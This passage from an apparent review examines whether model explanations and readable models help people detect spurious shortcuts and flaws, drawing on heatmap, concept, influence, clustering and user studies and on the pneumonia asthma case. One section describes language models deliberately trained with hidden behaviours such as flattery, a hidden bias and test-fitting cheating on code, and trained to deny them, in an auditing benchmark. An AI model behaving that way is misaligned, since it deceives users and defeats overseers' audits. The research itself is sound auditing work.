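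TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. It worked poorly for the blur, even when they tested for it. When they looked only at the six medical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between flawed and sound networks for any of the signals. TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies, so someone who has never thought of hospital tags will not test for them.

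A related method, ACE, tries to remove this dependence by cutting images into segments and treating the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

The remaining kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction. It estimates this influence from how much the error would change if an image counted for more in training. When the network was flawed and the X-ray had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images also had tags. Here too, to find the flaw, the user must choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the training images have in common. A common way to measure the quality of these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the input. Planting a flaw raised this share, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the flawed network more.

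Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. That is plausible, but their table shows no significant difference between flawed and sound networks on the false-alarm measure. By their own definition, that result would suggest the opposite.

### Why ordinary images give little away

A network that uses the tag to recognise one class must rely mostly on other features, such as the shapes of the bones, to classify images without tags. A correct explanation of such a prediction will point to the bones, just as it would for a network without this flaw. Similarly, no explanation of a typical approval by the loan tree includes the exception for people with thirty credit accounts.

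This reasoning can fail because a network can also treat a missing tag as evidence. If every pre-puberty image in training had a tag, its absence suggests another class, and a good explanation might highlight the empty corner.

The paper's conclusion is also more clear-cut than its scores. In the tag experiments, cause for concern was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four heatmap methods, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Flawed and sound networks therefore gave visibly different heatmaps for ordinary images. Only guided backpropagation gave similar ones, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75. But in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, its heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, and a method that is insensitive to much of the network can hardly distinguish a flawed network from a sound one.

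Even so, a difference between heatmaps may not help the engineer, who has only one network and no sound network to compare it with. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the flaw, because two sound networks trained from different random seeds may also produce different heatmaps. The paper's tables do not include that comparison.

### Two hundred people, told and not told

To see what people would make of the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each person saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, predictions alone. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely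 not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people who did not know about the signals to clearly reject the flawed models. Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected them, with a median of 2.

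The explanations did lower uninformed participants' ratings of flawed models, from 4 without any explanation to 3 with any of the three types. The paper marks these differences as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating only of flawed models, so they seem to have raised some justified doubt, but influential training images lowered the rating of sound models just as much. A rating of 3 might lead a careful company to investigate further, but it would not stop one in a hurry from using the model.

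The 54 participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* were more sceptical of a model with a planted background than of a normal model. Their median rating with either gradient maps or SmoothGrad was 2 for the flawed model and 4 for the normal one, while with Integrated Gradients it was 3 for both. Most said that the flawed model's heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

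The same study included a model trained on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Its heatmaps for the mislabelled images closely matched those from a correctly trained model (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Participants still firmly rejected the model, because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People can't detect a flawed model this way when it predicts the examples correctly, as it usually does if they contain the spurious signal.

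### Traces that software can detect

The explanations may contain evidence of the flaw that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human judge with a second classifier. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and a layer of random noise. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether a network was flawed. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 networks is the divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

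On one set of images, Integrated Gradients heatmaps gave accuracies of 0.987 to 1.00, and the classifier did almost as well on images from an unrelated class that did not contain the signal. On the other set, overall accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83, and it fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 for such images. Explanations based on influential training images gave accuracies of 0.68 to 0.89 across both sets, and concept-based explanations gave 0.57 to 0.74.

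These results refute the strong claim that explanations of ordinary images contain no information about a hidden flaw. However, Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that would alert a person, and they did not run a study with people. The result also depends on a good deal of prior knowledge, because the second classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the flaw it later had to detect. The signal was therefore unknown only to the networks' imagined user. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such collection. A more useful test would be to train the classifier on tags and stripes and then try it on blur.

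Their criticism of the three measures is convincing. They invented a perfect heatmap method and one that outputs only noise, and applied both to simple drawings of hearts and ovals. The "cause for concern" measure was 0.991 for the perfect method and 0.996 for the noise, so it did not distinguish them. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of about 0.0002 between random images, which shows how strongly the index depends on the images. Labels like "weak" and "high" mean little without a baseline for the images being compared.

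### Clustering many explanations

Comparing thousands of local explanations at once is another way to learn more from them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this to find flaws that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

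They studied a classifier from before the era of neural networks that performed very well on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model step by step, dividing it according to how much each part contributed, until every pixel has a share. For some horse pictures, most of the relevance lay on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

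They then confirmed the flaw by changing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

They had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. Their method for doing this at scale, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap for every image in a class, compares every pair, and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster. For horses, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

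It also exposed a flaw that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Clustering helps because nobody has to guess the signal in advance or happen to choose a tagged image. But it needs enough affected images to form a cluster, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it failed on this point when they retested SpRAy on small sets of about 1,000 images. In most of these sets, they made a signal match the class in all but 20 images, or gave all but 10 images of one class the same version of the signal and split the other class evenly. One set contained tissue samples from two hospitals with different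 colour casts, and the colour almost always matched the diagnosis. A network trained on this set scored 99.0% on held-out images with the same imbalance, but 55.3% on a balanced test.

SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly when the signal was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. When the signal was a watermark of varying strength on photographs of faces, it put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the signal was the sex of the person in the photograph, it found no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know the signal could have repeated this.

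In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found real spurious signals that the researchers had not planted. In one case it grouped tissue images by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and in another it grouped faces by background colour. The researchers did not test whether the networks relied on either feature.

The same study also used a counterfactual method, which avoids the problem with ordinary images because its alterations can introduce the spurious signal. In one example, the method made a faint watermark on an unsmiling face bolder and left the mouth unchanged, and the network's prediction changed to "smiling". Anyone comparing the two pictures can see that the network is relying on the watermark.

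Delzer and Bender also used such images to repair networks. A network trained on clean data stood in for a human expert and judged whether each altered image really belonged to the new class. Adding the misleading images to the training data with their correct labels raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% on one version of the faces. It did not improve accuracy on one version of the tissue images. The method also needs a good image generator and a judge who is reliable on rare cases.

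### Watermarks that attract attention regardless

Recent work has strengthened the evidence on false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third there were no watermarks. The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

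The researchers then gave all the networks the same test pictures, with and without watermarks, and applied five heatmap methods. Pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance in all three conditions, and the most in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

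An edge-detecting filter that uses no information from any network produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the numerical coding of light and dark, which leaves the pictures looking the same. With this reversed coding, two of the five methods gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark, under all three conditions. Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture.

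They apply this conclusion to the horse tag, arguing that layer-wise relevance propagation might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. That weakens the heatmap as evidence, but the diagnosis still holds because cutting and pasting the tag changed the predictions. A user who relies on heatmaps without running such an experiment will suspect many watermarks that the classifier ignores.

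One reservation is that an unfamiliar watermark can disturb a network that never saw one in training, so some of the importance assigned to it may be justified even though no shortcut is involved. Another is that the difference between useful and useless watermarks was tiny but very consistent, which fits the finding of Cardozo and colleagues that heatmaps contain faint traces of a flaw.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers by searching the training data instead of using heatmaps. It turns each candidate shortcut into a yes-or-no condition and applies it to every training text. It keeps the conditions that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. This method can find only shortcuts that are among the proposed candidates, but it doesn't depend on choosing an input that happens to reveal them.

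### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers now plant flaws in language models too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular settings, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

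The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity are the closest counterpart to heatmaps, and they helped less. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, which led the target to admit to faults it did not have. The investigator wasted effort on these false leads, which resemble the false alarms from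 heatmaps.

Sometimes a tool found the right evidence, but the investigator did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into more interpretable features, identified features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the same tool raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes sparse autoencoders as promising for simple spurious features but often unsuccessful on unfamiliar data.

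These results suggest that trying many different inputs is at least as important as explaining the outputs. The results may understate how much explanations can help, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools. In an earlier exercise of this kind that they describe, three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

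Planted flaws may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, but many are probably too easy. The planted hospital tag occupies a fixed area and marks a whole class, and the researchers kept only networks that followed it at least 85% of the time, whereas the naturally occurring horse tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures. In language models, the extra training that plants a behaviour changes a small part of the model's internal activity in a way that simple tools can read. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws arising in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Methods that miss an obvious planted flaw are unlikely to find a subtle natural one.

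On the other hand, developers do not normally train image classifiers or credit models to conceal their faults, as AuditBench did with its models. Experts may also notice natural flaws more readily than artificial ones. A radiologist who knows that hospitals label their images differently might suspect a tag without prompting, whereas a member of the public looking at dog pictures has no reason to suspect stripes.

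None of these experiments involved a flaw as rare as the loan tree's exception. The planted signals were common in the training data, and the difficulty was recognising them. With a rare flaw, people would also have to come across an affected input. In other experiments, researchers have planted rare triggers and tried to recover them as rules.

Most of the evidence also comes from images. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) applies the design to tabular data by adding a spurious feature to a set of six and explaining the models with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. Tables may well be an easier case, because the spurious feature has a name and its own column, unlike a blur in an image.

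The larger gap concerns models that people can read in full. A scoring system that used a hospital tag would list it among its features, so a reader would find it without having to choose a tagged X-ray. Readable models can still have the flaw, though. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with image classifiers that learn shortcuts even though they base their predictions on concepts a person can inspect. Its method has users go through the concepts and mark the irrelevant ones, which works only if users recognise which concepts are irrelevant.

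People may not be good at spotting a model's flaws from its explanations. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants judged concept-based explanations of how an AI system had interpreted a scene. They did not seem to notice when the system used irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones. Experiments with readable models of apartment prices test this ability more directly.

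## Experiments with people who can see the model's workings

The experiments with planted flaws mostly used networks that nobody can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice when a model gets an unusual case wrong if the model is simple enough to print next to each prediction. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

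### Four displays of one price model

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. They saw eight features of each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The simpler of two models used only two of these features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these weights and added the remaining six features. The models explained 82% of the variation in prices. For each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' predictions were identical for all but one apartment in the experiments, so differences between the groups came from the display, not the quality of the predictions.

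The 1,250 participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The first ten of these apartments were ordinary. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

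Seeing a model's workings may help more in other tasks. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles, and those who saw plots of each feature's effect made smaller errors on average. This was a descriptive trend over the whole task, and it provides little evidence about unusual cases.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The model pays $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The last two apartments in the test exploited this weakness, and the fourth experiment added a third:

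| Apartment | Size (sq ft) | Two-feature prediction | Eight-feature prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, two bathrooms | 750 | $1,190,000 | $1,099,550 | $649,000 |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms | 726 | $1,516,000 | $1,475,960 | None (invented) |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms | 350 | $1,140,000 | Not used | None (invented) |

The two-feature model would predict a price of $816,000 for the 726-square-foot apartment if it had one bathroom. Two more bathrooms in the same space nearly double the prediction.

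For the 726-square-foot apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the weights gave them the information they needed to spot the problem. The paper's statistics imply a gap of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million, which is small but in the opposite direction from what advocates of readable models would hope.

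The result was mixed for the apartment with two bathrooms, the only case where the models' rounded predictions differed ($1.2 million and $1.1 million). People's distance from the prediction did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw the weights made worse estimates of the sale price (p < 0.001). If every estimate had fallen between the sale price and the prediction, an estimate closer to one would have been farther from the other by the same amount, and the two measures would have agreed. Some estimates must have fallen outside that range, which makes this result harder to interpret.

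Having a model also increased people's errors on this apartment compared with having none, whether or not they could see the weights.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, because New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans. Again, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the prediction for the apartment with three bathrooms. The gap was about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000, which is proportionally larger than in the first experiment. For the apartment with two bathrooms, the difference in distance from the prediction was not quite significant (p = 0.069), and estimates of the sale price were again worse (p = 0.008).

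### Estimating first, and flagging unusual cases

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before hearing about any model. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, seeing the weights made no significant difference for either unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already looked at each apartment on its own were more likely to have noticed its layout.

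That is plausible, but the comparison is between separate experiments that differed in other ways. Participants in the third experiment practised on three apartments instead of ten. When they gave their final estimate, they could see their own first estimate, whereas participants in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's prediction.

The fourth experiment tested the idea directly with 800 participants. It used only the two-feature model, and participants were not asked to guess its predictions. For half of them, a red warning above each of the two invented apartments pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and included an instruction to take it into account.

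Again, without the warning, people who saw the weights corrected both predictions less than people who did not (p < 0.001). With the warning, participants overall moved further from the predictions, and the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. The remaining difference was not significant for either the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996) or the smaller one (p = 0.101).

A warning is easy to add, and the paper proposes training a second model to decide when to show one. That would be harder than writing the warning in the experiment, because the experimenters already knew that the layout was the problem and could say so. Suppose a bank using the loan tree flagged the rarest 1% of applications. Out of a million applicants it would flag 10,000, and even if these included all 50 who reach leaf E, 199 of every 200 warnings would be about other applicants. Loan officers might soon stop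 reading them. The paper also suggests asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the weights until somebody requests them, but it did not test hiding the weights.

### Is overload the cause?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, in which people attend to the numbers on the screen and overlook the apartment's odd layout. They also consider anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people who knew the weights could work out the model's high prediction and had that number in front of them when they gave their own estimate. People who did not know the weights guessed too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the layout. Anchoring on these guesses cannot fully explain the gap, because it persisted in the fourth experiment, where people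 were not asked to guess the model's prediction.

The warning's effect supports the overload account, because pointing out a layout helps most if people have missed it. But the warning also included an instruction to act on that information, which could have swayed people who had already noticed the layout but trusted the formula anyway. The experiments did not measure what participants noticed.

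Two weights and a constant also give people little to take in. If overload were the main cause, people should have missed the extra bathrooms more often with eight visible weights than with two, but the researchers found no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected mistakes. The display with eight weights did give the worst results on ordinary apartments, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

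Another possibility is that people find a simple formula persuasive. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the model's two weights gave first estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen that prediction. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the weights from earlier examples. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will overprice a third bathroom, as the model does.

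In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as logical rules or as a point score. People relied more on the point score and made more serious errors with it. When the point score had fractional weights, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. This is some evidence against a pure overload account, which would predict that a more complicated display does more harm.

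An experiment on used-car prices also suggests that people find agreement reassuring. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

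Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrule wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). All of the change came from cars for which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, people overruled 25.0% of wrong advice when they saw the separate verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference (46.7% and 46.2%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be correct when the verdicts agreed.

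The screen showed the same amount of information in both situations, so overload alone does not explain this pattern. However, GPT-5.1 is opaque, and the separate verdicts came from separate queries, so they did not show how it reached its overall verdict. The cases of wrong advice also came from only 16 cars.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Raters who received wrong AI judgements together with evidence and reasoning were significantly less accurate than raters without help. When raters saw only the wrong judgement, their accuracy dropped less, and the drop was not significant.

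The amount of information can still matter. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model's predictions of who would pass the bar exam for lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

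Participants saw either basic information, that information with accuracy statistics, or both plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All of it was true, but none of it disclosed the model's rule, and nobody worked the rule out. People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 reported a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Showing the rule would have taken less space than any of these displays and made the discrimination obvious, so the experiment is evidence against padding an explanation, not against readable models.

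### Data scientists looking for problems

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public, paid them a fixed amount, and used one kind of model in one market. Their clearest results come from invented apartments, and the first two experiments included only one such apartment. Professionals might make better use of a readable model.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six saw plots of a GAM's curves, and five saw SHAP displays of an opaque model. Interviews with six other data scientists had identified six common difficulties, which the researchers built into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as if somebody had filled in missing ages with the average.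 This produced a sharp rise in predicted income at age 38.

Each participant answered a question about every difficulty, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding it:

| Difficulty | Participants who found it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Census data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| Too few examples to guide improvements | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 |
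| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six on average, even though the questions directed them to the right features. Some explained the oddities away. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

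The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as less ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents gave ratings more favourable than neutral. Only 1.9% gave an accurate description when asked what the scores on the GAM curves or the equivalent SHAP plots meant.

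Some results favour readable models. GAM users read their displays more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, and they were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. People with longer experience of machine learning were less willing to put the model into use. The survey had no group without displays, so it cannot show whether the displays made anyone's judgement worse. It does show that people can look at a plot of a flaw without recognising the flaw. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found that making the displays interactive did not help practitioners.

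### Fraud analysts at work

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) came closest to ordinary working conditions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop and approved, declined or escalated each one. The shop's model is an opaque collection of many decision trees, so the study concerns explanations of single predictions rather than readable models.

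The analysts reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays. Five displays added a list of features to the model's risk score. Three of the lists came from explanation methods: TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for trees), LIME, and TreeInterpreter, which also divides a prediction among the features. The other two lists were placebos, one of randomly chosen features and one of obviously irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Lost revenue is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the shop, and an approved fraud adds much more to it than a blocked honest purchase of the same value.

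| Display | Lost revenue | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| With risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
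| With score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Adding a real explanation did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. But the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

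The lower share of frauds caught with explanations could be due to chance, because only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, or about eight per display. The order of the displays is another weakness. The analysts saw the plain score before any explanations and saw the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore such lists. An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts, attributed better accuracy to explanations, but half of its purchases were fraudulent and it did not account for the purchases' value.

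Analysts at this shop mostly review purchases with middling risk scores, because the system approves or declines the others automatically. The study is therefore more informative about doubtful cases than about confident errors. A medical study described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is closer to a test of confident errors. It gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose. Showing them predictions and explanations from a deliberately biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias, though much of the drop may have come from the wrong predictions.

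### Reading the model before deciding cases

Most of these participants were making a decision about a particular case. Reading a model in advance to find out where it will fail is a different task, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did themselves when they designed their experiments. They saw from the model's weight for bathrooms that it would put an unreasonable value on extra ones, so they made up apartments to exploit this flaw. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

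The same weights thus helped people who were looking for a fault but hindered people who were pricing apartments. The researchers knew the subject, had time, and expected to find something wrong. The data scientists had a similar task but still missed most of the problems, so looking for faults does not guarantee finding them. Experts have found serious flaws in medical models by going through every curve or rule before anyone used the model on a patient.

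## Case reports of flaws found by reading a whole model

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home instead of in hospital. They trained several kinds of model to predict who would die. One model, a set of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Because of this discovery, the researchers decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, on patients.

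### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model on data from 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Each patient's data included 46 features from the medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The models were trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. A model's error rate was the share of patients who died among those it predicted would survive. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether they picked out the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%.

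One of the eight was a program that searched for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it. A typical rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The program chose a subset of rules by weighing their mistakes, and the researchers could make a death among "low risk" patients count up to 80 times as much as a needless admission. The resulting sets had 90 to 427 rules.

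Neither paper prints the asthma rule. The story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. It explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule therefore described a real pattern, but a hospital that followed it and sent asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their death rate.

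Deleting the rule was easy. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data, and they knew ways to fix that too, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. But they worried about what else it had learned, because they could not tell. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but changing one weight corrected the error.

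Caruana and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On the 14,199 patients, the network was only about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression, which scored 0.843. The gap was much wider in a second dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) analyse in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The network scored 0.863 there and logistic regression 0.774, but a set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and Cooper, Abraham and colleagues suggest that the method used to choose its variables may have caused the drop. On either dataset, the project could have had a readable model without losing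 much accuracy.

### Why a held-out test rewards the flaw

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the test records. If an expert corrects the prediction to 20%, the model will appear to overestimate the risk fourfold, and its measured accuracy will fall. A larger test set from the same hospitals would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

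The models predicted deaths under the care patients had actually received, but the decision depended on what would happen at home. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They added that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical. The assumption fails for asthma patients, but nothing in the records marks them as an exception.

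The second dataset included people treated at home, but the problem remained. In the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, the network picked 394 of the 686 test patients for home treatment. Five of them (1.3%) died or had another serious outcome, compared with five of the 280 patients whom doctors had treated at home (1.8%). This comparison makes the network look at least as safe as the doctors, but it assumes that the 132 of its 394 patients who had been treated in hospital would have done equally well at home.

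### The same pattern as a curve

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on the 14,199 patients, using the same split into training and test data. It had 46 curves and ten terms for pairs of features. On these data, the readable GAM was no less accurate than a random forest, an opaque collection of decision trees. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the forest.

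The asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can repair the curve by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve is centred to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. But the expert cannot learn from the data how far to raise the risk, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

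Removing the asthma column and retraining the model would be less reliable, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and a retrained model might reconstruct part of the pattern from them. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature can change the remaining curves.

They read the other curves and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating further before anyone edits these curves.

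### Data faults and treatment effects in curves

A sudden jump or dip in a curve can also reveal how the data were recorded or how the patients were treated. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports two examples from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. The table lists these with three from the pneumonia model.

| Feature | Shape of the curve | Suggested cause | Evidence for that cause |
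|---|---|---|---|
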